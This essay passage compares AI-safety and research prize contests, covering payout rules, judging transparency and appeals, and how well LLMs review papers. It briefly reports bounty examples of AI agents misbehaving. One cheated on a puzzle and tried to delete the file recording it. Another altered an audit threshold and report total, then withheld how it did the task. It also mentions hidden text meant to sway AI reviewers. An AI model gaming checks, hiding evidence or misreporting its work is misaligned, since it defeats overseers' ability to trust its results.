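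By its end, the Inverse Scaling Prize had drawn over 80 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no higher prizes. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that the organisers had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have justified a grand prize. At the advertised $5,000 each, the third prizes came to $55,000 of the $250,000 on offer.

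An organiser who keeps whatever the judges withhold has a financial reason to be strict, and entrants cannot easily tell strict judging from stinginess. In this case, later results support the judges. In the comments on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, a reader cited research in which PaLM, a very large Google model, reversed the decline on nearly all the tasks tested. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored close to 100% on the betting task. The researchers who tested PaLM cautioned that it often did little better than guessing, and larger models still did worse on one task, which redefined symbols such as π. Even so, most of the problems were evidently not robust. Judges of purely conceptual work rarely get such a quick check on a decision to withhold money.

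ARC Prize did not award the grand prize in its 2025 puzzle contest, but it paid for partial progress in two ways. One was to split $50,000 by rank among the five best-scoring teams. Prizes based on rank don't reflect how far apart the entries are. The third team scored 12.64% and the fifth 6.53%, yet each received $5,000.

The second way was a paper competition judged by a jury. According to ARC Prize (2025), the number of papers nearly doubled in a year. The three main awards were $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000. The organisers added five runner-up prizes of $2,500 each, which raised the total from $75,000 to $87,500, and gave eight more papers honourable mentions with no money listed. The additions let the jury recognise more than three papers from an unusually strong field without reducing the main awards.

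The jury's preferences differed a good deal from the scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the best paper's method was a network with just 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and it solved 8% of the newer puzzles. The third-placed paper's method solved about 4%. A paper on the program that won the scored competition with 24% got only an honourable mention. On scores alone, the organisers would have paid little or nothing for the two smaller methods. The jury evidently put more value on showing how much such tiny networks could do, although nobody can yet say whether that will matter more than a higher score.

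### Small tiers and eight criteria

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used discretionary tiers with far smaller sums. It asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. It received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes, one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250 (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*).

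Each entrant supplied a prompt and a self-contained computing environment, so the organisers could run an agent themselves and check whether the behaviour happened. Measurements played a similar role in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The team judged the rest by eight criteria. An example had to be realistic for current or near-future AI, plausible in its setting, new, harmful and a clear threat. It also had to arise without a contrived prompt, be explainable in two or three sentences, and be interesting enough to spread widely.

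In the $1,000 example, the organisers' agent had to solve a puzzle by working out every move itself. It wrote a program to generate all 255 moves instead. When the puzzle software detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

In one of the $500 examples, a financial audit had failed a check because it flagged too few transactions. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the total in the report by hand. It declined to say how it had done the task when asked afterwards.

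The puzzle is easier to explain, but the audit is closer to something that could hurt people. Turtayev and colleagues give no weights for the criteria, so a reader can't tell why one entry won twice as much as the other. A different team could have reversed the two prizes without breaking any published rule. Only $500 is at stake, so this hardly matters financially, though the top tier probably brings the winner more attention.

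### How the totals compare

The published totals show how differently the organisers spread their money. The figures for ELK and the AI Alignment Awards include honourable mentions.

| Contest | Payout rule | Entries | Share paid | Average award | Payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | Discretionary sums | About 99 | About 17% | $3,529 | About $606 |
| ELK prize | Threshold with higher tiers | 197 | 28% | $4,893 | $1,391 |
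| AI Alignment Awards | Discretionary tiers | 118 | 10% | $5,500 | $559 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Six ranked prizes | 135 | 4% | $37,500 | $1,667 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Tiers with planned limits | Over 80 | Under 14% | $5,000 | Under $690 |
| ARC Prize 2025, papers | Ranked prizes, later extended | 90 | 9% | $10,938 | $972 |
| Palisade bounty | Discretionary tiers | 295 | 3% | $417 | $13 |

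Two rows are slightly uncertain. The results of the AI Alignment Prize's third round list people instead of entries. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* counts five honourable mentions but names six recipients, so either two people shared a mention or the organisers paid $1,000 more than the table assumes.

Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center spent similar amounts per entry, but Open Philanthropy paid for only 6 of its 135 entries, while the Center paid for 56 of its 197. The difference suits their aims, since $5,000 can fund a few weeks of a newcomer's work, while a $50,000 prize may persuade a busy expert to write a serious challenge to the funder's views.

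These figures are not wages, because a 500-word essay and a long technical paper each count as one entry. They also depend on how many people enter. If 100 more people had entered the Worldviews Contest, the payout per entry would have fallen to about $957, and Open Philanthropy would have spent more time judging but no more money. If the Alignment Research Center had received 100 more proposals of the same quality, it would have owed about $139,000 more. A crowded contest is therefore a financial risk for the entrants when prizes are fixed, and for the organiser when every entry that meets a threshold is paid.

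### Who deserves the money

All these rules assume that the judges know whose idea they are paying for. The Alignment Research Center retroactively rewarded four people: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). The last three awards were below the minimum for later winners. Still, paying for earlier work is sensible if an organiser may run more contests, because researchers who expect to be paid only for new entries have a reason to withhold good ideas until the next contest opens.

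Dalrymple, who posts as Davidad, then asked the Center to give a quarter of his prize to Scott Viteri. He estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without reading an earlier comment by Viteri. He based the split on the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order in which the contributors could join.

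Count the finished idea as 1. If Dalrymple arrives first, he adds 1/2, his chance of having the idea alone, and Viteri's comment adds the other 1/2. If Viteri arrives first, his comment adds nothing by itself, and Dalrymple then adds 1. Their shares are

Dalrymple: (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4

Viteri: (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4

A quarter of $5,000 is $1,250. Dalrymple wrote in the discussion of the first-round results that he believed the Alignment Research Center had made the change. Viteri also won $10,000 in that round for his own proposal.

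The calculation depends entirely on the estimate of one half, which only Dalrymple could make. We have little reason to distrust his estimate, since it cost him money. But if organisers required every winner to share prizes this way, winners would have a reason not to acknowledge the comments that had helped them. Voluntary sharing avoids that problem, but it rewards helpers only when the winner is generous.

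The Center said it would have awarded Holden Karnofsky $15,000 for his first-round proposals, but he could not receive the money because he sat on its board. Naming the sum still gave him public credit.

Excluding insiders from payment does not make the judging independent. Entrants submitted their ELK proposals by sharing a document with the Center, so the judges presumably knew when a proposal came from a member of their own board. In a contest with a fixed number of prizes, an insider who won a place but declined the money could also keep someone else from winning, unless the organisers gave the prize to the next entrant.

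## Reasons, feedback and appeals

An entrant who suspects that the judges favoured a colleague or misread a proposal can do little about it without knowing how the judges decided. Organisers can disclose who judged the entries, what criteria the judges used, why each winner won and why each other entry lost. All four alignment contests published something about their criteria, but none gave public reasons for every rejection.

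GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, explained itself more fully in its Change Our Mind contest. In the autumn of 2022, it offered prizes to outsiders who could find faults in its staff's estimates of how much good each charity does per dollar.

| Contest | Who judged | Criteria | Why winners won | Why others lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | Named people | General aims, no weights | A sentence or two each in three rounds, nothing in the fourth | Private comments for some entrants |
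| ELK prize | The Center's researchers | Published counterexamples | Explained by type of proposal | Honourable mentions explained by type; short emails to at least one other entrant |
| AI Alignment Awards | Named people | Published, with weights in the early rules | One judge's comment each | Nothing published |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Anonymous staff | Two, with weights | General remarks about the whole group | Nothing published |
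| Change Our Mind | Two staff members, by job title | Five, with weights | Detailed replies to both first-prize entries | Nothing on individual entries |

An entrant learns very little from the criteria alone. Someone who lost the Worldviews Contest could know both criteria and their weights but not whether the judges found the essay unconvincing, unclear, or convincing but familiar.

Readers may also doubt that judges kept to the criteria. Commenting on the results of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest, *Cause Exploration Prizes*, an entrant noted that forum votes had predicted the winners well, if honourable mentions were counted, and wondered whether the judges had used other criteria. A staff member replied that blind, independent review had mostly determined the selection. In another competition, the rules allowed AI help if entrants disclosed it. One entrant who did so said that the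 organisers put these entries through an extra quality filter that the rules had not mentioned, and that they explained it only after weeks of silence and a public complaint.

### The fifth proposal

The best-documented challenge to a judges' decision came from an ELK entrant called P, apparently the first-round winner whom the Alignment Research Center listed as wishing to remain anonymous. P had already won money for other work and was disputing the decision to give P's fifth proposal only an honourable mention.

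Most ELK proposals train a reporter to turn the predictor's internal state into an answer. P wanted to train a model in the opposite direction, so that it would take a question and a correct answer and learn which internal states usually go with them. To answer a new question, people would then compare the possible answers using Bayes' rule:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A)

Q is the question, A is a possible answer and z is the predictor's internal state. If "gone" and "safe" are equally likely beforehand, but z is nine times as likely when the diamond is gone as when it is safe, the formula gives a 90% chance that the diamond is gone.

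P expected a penalty on computation to favour the honest version of this model. An honest model can map the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A model that copies human beliefs has to work out every situation in which a person would say "diamond", including one with a screen in front of the camera. Since the answers in the training cases are correct, this extra work doesn't improve its performance in training.

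In the comments under the results, P assumed that the judges had rejected the proposal because a reporter could vary its answers at random, and argued that this objection did not apply. A researcher at the Center replied that they had filed it with the proposals to make a reporter useful to a second AI, which fail because the reporter can hide messages in its answers. P could not have known this from the results, because the Center had not consistently listed the same person under more than one heading.

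P answered that hidden messages were no problem either. In those other proposals, a reporter scores better by packing information into its answers. P's model would score better only by matching the actual relationship between answers and internal states, so using a remark about the far side of the moon as a code would worsen its score.

The researcher looked at the document again, admitted misremembering it, and described a way the idea might fail. After another round of questions about missing details, P pointed to where the proposal's first page specified the type of model. The researcher then realised that they had been reading P's second submission throughout the discussion, not the fifth.

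After that clarification, the researcher called the approach more promising than the similar ones that hidden messages defeat. They still suspected that something like the careful-thief counterexample would break it, but said their sketch was "not yet a formal description" and this proposal seemed somewhat harder to defeat. P replied that behaving as the researcher feared would make a model neither simpler nor more accurate, and suggested writing out the objection as pseudocode. Nobody in the discussion mentioned changing the award.

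It is therefore unclear whether P should have won a prize. The Center had promised at least $5,000 if the listed counterexamples failed, and the researcher ended up relying on a variation of one of them without having worked it out. But the judges had filed the proposal under a different objection, which the researcher no longer pressed.

The Center had said it had no time to correct mistakes, which is understandable with 197 proposals. But the researcher spent time on several careful replies, most of them about the wrong document. It would have taken a minute to check at the start that both people meant the same submission.

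P could at least argue with a published counterexample. Another ELK entrant, a newcomer to the field, received short comments from the Center on the experience of working on the problem but none on the analysis. A follow-up went unanswered, so the newcomer asked on LessWrong whether the work was "Not Even Wrong". One reader explained that the analysis had reduced the problem to a few true-or-false values, which left an AI with nothing to learn from. Another pointed out that the newcomer had called the AI's workings unknown while defining exactly what the AI had to do. The newcomer agreed with some of this. These readers gave the missing feedback for free, but only because the newcomer was willing to publish a rejected proposal.

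### Questions after the Worldviews Contest

Mowshowitz had a practical complaint about the lack of reasons in Schukraft's announcement. Each winning essay made several claims, and readers could not tell which ones the judges had found useful, which had merely sharpened a disagreement, and which the judges had mostly rejected. The authors and judges had put in a lot of effort, which he expected to go to waste by default.

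Shay Ben Moshe asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's mind in one of the ways the organisers had listed beforehand. He thought even a "no" would be valuable, because people would learn that the contest had been less useful than its organisers hoped. Max H asked whether the judges had come across any compelling rebuttals to the winners.

Geoffrey Miller asked only for reactions to his losing essay, which argued that a moral backlash against the AI industry could slow progress towards AGI. He was still refining the argument and said he would appreciate any response, even by private email. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered him in the discussion, though someone may have written to him.

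Other readers guessed at the judges' reasons. One, who thought AI could not be a more urgent problem, was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be deciding it was less urgent. Another assumed the judges had only wanted to reward good, original arguments, but still asked which argument in each essay had mattered most.

Open Philanthropy could have partly answered this by publishing two average scores for each of the six winners, one for changing beliefs and one for clarifying concepts. Readers could then have seen whether an essay won mainly by persuading people or by clarifying concepts.

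### Final and binding

Entrants had few formal ways to contest the result. Open Philanthropy's rules made its decisions final and required legal disputes over the prizes to go to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Entrants had to bring their claims individually. They could use a small claims court if the claim qualified, and people living in the UK or Canada were not limited to arbitration.

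An entrant could opt out of arbitration by sending a notice within 60 days of submitting an essay. Entries closed on 31 May 2023, so the last opt-outs were due on 30 July. Schukraft announced the winners two months later, so entrants had to decide how to pursue any complaint about the results before they knew them.

The arbitrator would have had to follow the contest rules, including the one that made the sponsor's decisions final. So arbitration probably wouldn't have helped someone who thought an essay deserved an 8 instead of a 6, though it might have helped a winner if Open Philanthropy had failed to pay. Unlike the contest's judges, the arbitrator would also have had to explain the essential findings in writing.

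### How GiveWell explained itself

GiveWell's terms also made the judges' decisions final, but its staff still explained them. The judges gave 30% of the marks for the likelihood that an entry would affect funding, 20% each for the importance of the issue and overall impression, and 15% each for clarity and accuracy. They received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000. GiveWell paid $500 for each of the other 39 entries.

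Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared a first prize for six criticisms of GiveWell's estimates for adding chlorine to drinking water. GiveWell answered all six. It declined to add a study they wanted included because the study's implied effect seemed implausible across its whole range of uncertainty, the result differed from the other strong evidence, and this one study would have changed the combined estimate considerably. It agreed that it had probably made a small calculation error and that it had treated future deaths inconsistently across analyses. Overall, it expected to change its estimate for one chlorination programme by very roughly 5 to 10%.

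Noah Haber won the other first prize for an essay on uncertainty. Suppose two charities do equal good, but the evidence about one is much less precise. The estimate for that charity is more likely to be far too high, so a funder who always picks the highest estimate will pick uncertain charities too often. Haber recommended rerunning the calculations many times with different plausible values. GiveWell agreed that the problem was real but doubted this solution, partly because it would make the models harder for outsiders to understand.

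GiveWell told readers roughly how much an essay had changed its views and which points it did not accept. Ben Moshe later asked Open Philanthropy to do much the same.

Readers could also respond to the reasons. One commenter suggested a simpler way to show uncertainty, using the example of a text-message reminder that is worth $2 but costs between $0.10 and $1. Dividing $2 by the average cost gives about 3.6. Dividing it by the lowest and highest costs separately gives 20 and 2, which average 11. The commenter trusted neither answer, but thought the separate cases made it obvious that somebody should find out the real cost. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), by a researcher who had helped estimate how many child deaths safe water prevents, also discussed the winning entries.

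Salisbury, a senior research associate at GiveWell, later replied to Haber and other critics at more length. GiveWell's staff thought they were already mostly avoiding the problem by treating their inputs sceptically, but they admitted they had not always done this and planned to be more consistent. They still decided against modelling the uncertainty in every number. Haber did not get the method he wanted, but the reply lets anyone who thinks GiveWell was wrong see which reasoning to dispute.

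GiveWell's task was easier than an alignment panel's. GiveWell had a quarter as many entries as the ELK contest, and many of them concerned numbers in a spreadsheet, where staff can confirm a mistake. It also gave detailed reasons for only two entries. But one researcher read all 49 and listed 100 separate suggestions, noting whether GiveWell planned to work on each. Sharing a list like that would give most entrants an answer with very little extra work.

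### Whether replies change decisions

Many computer science conferences let authors reply to reviewers before the final decision. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied over 4,000 reviews and about 1,200 author replies from a large conference on language processing. The replies had a small but statistically significant effect on final scores, especially for borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended much more on their initial score and how far it was from the other reviewers' initial scores, so reviewers changed their scores more to match one another than in response to authors.

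Reviewers who kept their scores after reading replies might have been stubborn, or the replies might have given them little reason to change. Ryan Liu, Steven Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran an experiment with 108 researchers to test whether reviewers stick to their first scores. Some participants scored a flawed version of a paper and could revise their scores after the flaw was corrected. The others saw only the corrected version. The first group's revised scores did not differ detectably from the second group's scores.

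These results suggest that reviewers will change a score when someone clearly removes the problem, but most replies do not do this. Similarly, in the ELK dispute, the researcher conceded immediately on discovering the wrong document, but the disagreement about whether the idea would work stayed open. A contest can probably get most of the benefit of appeals by accepting only claims of a specific misreading and having someone other than the original judge check them.

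### Named or anonymous judges

Keeping judges' identities secret stops entrants from writing for particular judges, as Open Philanthropy intended. It also protects judges from lobbying and makes it easier for a junior employee to criticise a well-known researcher. But it means readers cannot check whether a judge had a connection with a winner. Open Philanthropy's rules barred staff, their close relatives and members of their households from entering, but allowed a judge's friends and co-authors to enter.

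Because the AI Alignment Awards named its judges, readers could argue about their expertise, and entrants could read what Soares had written about the shutdown problem before writing an essay for him to judge. GiveWell disclosed only its two judges' job titles, so readers could learn what the judges worked on but not whom they knew.

Organisers could avoid much of this trade-off by naming the judges after the deadline. Entrants would not know which judges to write for, and readers could still check for conflicts of interest. Judges would lose some protection from disappointed entrants, but organisers could reduce the pressure on them by publishing one agreed comment on each entry without revealing who wrote it.

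### The cost of a paragraph for everyone

Suppose a contest receives 200 entries, and a judge who has just read an entry and taken notes needs 15 minutes to write a paragraph about it. A colleague then spends five minutes checking the paragraph. At 20 minutes per entry, the feedback takes about 67 hours. If a quarter of the entrants write back and answering each one takes half an hour, that adds 25 hours, for a total of 92. One person could do this in a little over two weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, it would cost $9,200, or about 3% of what the Alignment Research Center paid out for ELK.

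These times are guesses, and they depend heavily on judges writing each paragraph right after reading the entry. If judges wait until the results are out and have to reread everything, 45 minutes per entry is more realistic, and the paragraphs alone would take 150 hours.

There are objections to giving feedback besides the time it takes. One grant-maker argued that quick feedback seldom improves people's plans, and that applicants may take it too seriously because it comes from someone with money. Others who had read applications said that many rejected ideas made no sense, which is unpleasant to tell someone, and that mentioning one obvious improvement can give false hope when there are several other problems.

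Entrants might also start writing to the judges' known tastes. The Alignment Research Center reduced this danger within its own contest by announcing the first-round winners without summaries or counterexamples, which it said it would release only after the final deadline. Later contests are harder to protect. Schukraft did not want other researchers to treat the winning essays as a guide to the best topics, but a list of winners without reasons may be a worse guide, because readers can copy a topic without knowing what the judges liked about the essay.

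Judges may soften comments that everyone will read, though the AI Alignment Awards judges published reservations about nearly all of the winners.

The objections are much weaker against short feedback. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends distinguishing between near misses, people who need more training, long shots and people who applied to the wrong programme. One funder told an applicant that their project was not near the top of the rejected ones and would therefore get no detailed feedback. This took no extra work because the funder had already ranked the applications. The applicant dropped the project and later thought that was the right decision.

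A contest could label all 200 entries in the same way in just over three hours, at a minute each. Writing a paragraph on each of only the 40 best entries that did not win would take another 13 hours. This seems a better use of time than writing 200 paragraphs, because judges are most likely to have misjudged entries near the cutoff for a prize, and replies also have the most effect there.

Appeals from those entrants would correct only wrongly denied prizes, since winners have no reason to appeal. To find undeserved awards, organisers need critics who know why the judges chose the winners. Mowshowitz already had a rebuttal to the interest-rate essay, but he could not tell whether it answered the argument that had impressed the judges.

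## Language models as reviewers of research

Writing feedback for 200 entrants could take one person more than two weeks. In 2025 a conference used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write full reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day. An organiser with too many entries needs to know how good LLM reviews are and which tasks to trust LLMs with.

The safest use of an LLM is to comment on entries. It can point out problems to an author or a judge, who can ignore any comment they find mistaken. Screening is riskier, because if an LLM wrongly rejects an entry, probably nobody will read it again. Deciding awards is harder than either, because it requires telling the best entries apart, which human reviewers do unreliably.

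### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that organisers use to score, rank or review entries. The simplest method is to give the model an entry and a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each score, then ask it for scores with reasons. This works better for some criteria than others. An LLM could have scored the Worldviews Contest's essays for clarity, but it could only have guessed how far each one would change a panellist's mind.

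Rubric scores are also hard to compare, since one model's 4 may be another's 2. Organisers can instead show the LLM two entries at a time and ask which is better. To turn many such results into one ranking, they can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry a score s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

An entry's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two entries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An entry one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual results most likely.

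Suppose essay A beats essay B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats essay C equally often. A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points, so A is about 2.2 points above C. The model then predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared them. This saves a lot of work, because the 135 Worldviews essays form 9,045 pairs, but giving each essay 20 comparisons would take only 1,350 comparisons in total.

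In this model, entries differ only along a single scale. If A always beats B because it is clearer, B always beats C because it is more original, and C always beats A because it is more rigorous, all three get the same score. Adding a point to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so judges can't tell from the scores whether any entry deserves a prize. Pairwise comparison therefore suits a contest with ranked prizes better than one with a threshold, like ELK.

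### Comments for reviewers and authors

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an AI commented on reviews rather than papers. The researchers randomly assigned papers to groups in which all, half or none of the reviews could receive comments. Five linked LLMs drafted, merged, checked and formatted the comments. Most were requests to make vague criticisms more specific. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

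Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose those cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so typical revisions may have improved the reviews less.

The comments had little effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers in the groups with comments and 30.8% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising because the system only helped reviewers express criticisms they already had. A contest that used it might give entrants better feedback but would probably pick mostly the same winners.

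For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI added one clearly labelled LLM review to the human reviews of every paper that reached the full review stage. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft review. It cost less than $1 per paper. The LLM gave no scores, and AAAI told reviewers that only people would decide which papers advanced.

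*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses about the human and AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

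Responding to the survey was voluntary. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The AI could not give low scores, and some authors may have marked down human reviewers who did. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

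Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt for the same task caught 43%. The full system did best on correctness errors, catching 76%, and worst on significance errors, catching 45%. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, so the system lost some of that stage's findings when it compiled the final review. In written comments, respondents complained most often about poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact, which is the kind of judgement that judges of conceptual work need most.

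ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered authors AI comments on their papers before its 2026 deadline. The tool covered about 4,500 papers and usually took around half an hour per paper, and the reviewers did not see its comments. Contest organisers could easily do the same for early entries, even if there were too many for the judges to comment on.

It is harder to tell whether such comments improve the work. *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers* (Yanjiang, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with over 31,000 preprints in which AI feedback increased revision rates by 12.55%, but revision does not necessarily improve a paper.

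### Screening at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, let AI reject papers before any expert had read them. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, so AI had also done much of the research.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The organisers first adjusted the models' instructions until their scores tracked human scores on old ICLR papers. They sent the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and then accepted 48.

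The three models used the scale very differently. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only favourable results.

If one judge is equally generous to every paper, the order of the averages stays the same, but more papers pass a fixed cutoff. A paper with 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini would average 4 and pass. Gemini's average score was 1.23 points higher than Claude's. If Gemini's scores were lowered by that amount, the same paper would average about 3.6 and fail. Organisers can avoid this by adjusting for each judge's average, or by sending a fixed number of the highest-ranked papers to the experts.

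The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. If their errors were independent, the average of all three scores would have a reliability of about 0.73 by the Spearman–Brown formula, higher than the 0.50 to 0.65 of the Norwegian grant panels. But the models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Bianchi and colleagues could compare the models with experts only on the 79 papers that passed the models' screening. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. The experts did not review the 174 papers the models rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good. Some authors have also tried to sway AI reviewers with text hidden in their papers.

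### What conferences allowed in 2026

The big machine-learning conferences left judgement to human reviewers. ICML let authors require reviewers who would not use LLMs at all. Other authors might get reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM to explain a concept, find related work or polish a finished review, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors.

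ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken LLM rules they had agreed to follow. ICLR required people to disclose any use of an LLM and held reviewers responsible for what they submitted.

A NeurIPS experiment designed for 2026 should show more about how LLM help affects reviews. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a volunteer reviewer to work without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had. ICML also planned to compare reviews written under its two policies. Neither conference appears to have published results yet.

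### Missed errors and shared blind spots

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how many mistakes newer models miss. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle (a wrong sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that added up to more than 100, or a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion).

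They tested three leading models with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and again with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The models caught the following shares of the errors in the astrophysics papers.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, although detailed instructions helped the two weaker models considerably. An organiser who picked just any leading model could end up with a reviewer that missed nearly nine in ten errors.

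Misrepresented citations were especially hard to catch. In the astrophysics papers, none of the three models found more than about 22% of them with either prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7%. That system also had the highest overall detection rate on astrophysics, at 70.6%. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did slightly better, at 81.1% compared with the system's 76.7%.

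Two smaller models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. One had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. That training evidently did not teach it to find mistakes, though its small size may partly explain the result.

False alarms were less of a problem, at under 10% for most systems. But the test covered only objective errors that a reviewer could point to, not novelty or significance, so it cannot show how well these models would judge an essay that has a mistaken premise but no errors of fact or arithmetic.

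For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

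The format probably helped the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms and support each with quotations. The human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms, and a reviewer who lists everything will include some weak points. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only produce plausible filler.

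The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers did. Most of these mistakes happened because the models did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and their supplements, or treated minor issues as serious.

Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. The overlap was 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers used models from three companies. Adding a second or third LLM to a panel therefore brings in fewer new objections than adding another person.

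### Order, length and familiar prose

Earlier studies of LLM judges, mostly on short chatbot answers, found that some judges favoured the answer shown first, the longer answer, or text they had generated themselves. It is less clear how strongly current models show these biases when they review essays.

Order bias is the easiest of these to correct. If an LLM favours the entry it reads first, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a bonus added to that entry's score. With a bonus of 0.4 points, the first of two equally good entries wins about 60% of the time. If organisers show every pair in both orders, each entry gets the bonus once and the effect largely cancels. They can also measure the bonus by counting how often the winner changes when they swap the order.

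Changing the order of entries does not cancel a preference for long or familiar prose, because an entry keeps those features in any position. One way to test for a length preference is to give the judge an essay and a longer version that adds repetition but no new argument, and see whether the longer version scores higher.

Agents4Science was a good opportunity to test whether models favour their own text. Authors had used GPT models for 62.5% of the accepted papers and Gemini and Claude for a third each, sometimes in combination, and models from the same three families scored the papers. Bianchi and colleagues did not report whether each judge gave higher scores to papers written with models from its own family. They published the papers and reviews, so others could still check.

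### Can models tell a good argument from a bad one?

There is much less evidence on conceptual work. Caspar Oesterheld, who entered the AI Alignment Prize in 2018, later helped compile questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which somebody predicts a person's choice and acts on the prediction before the person chooses. Such questions can test whether a model can identify what a decision theory recommends, or which theory its answers favour, but judging a contest also requires recognising when an argument fails.

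Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested this more directly. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them from 0 to 1, and five other people each rated fewer. The ratings covered how central the disputed point was to the argument, how strongly the critique attacked it, whether the critique was correct and clear, and how good it was overall.

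One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique of it says the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision.

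A better critique points to the second premise. Anyone who claims that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is also endorsing her moral beliefs, so that premise introduces the "ought". The experts gave this critique at least 0.95. The two critiques have similar wording and reach the same conclusion, so a judge has to follow the logic to see that only one works.

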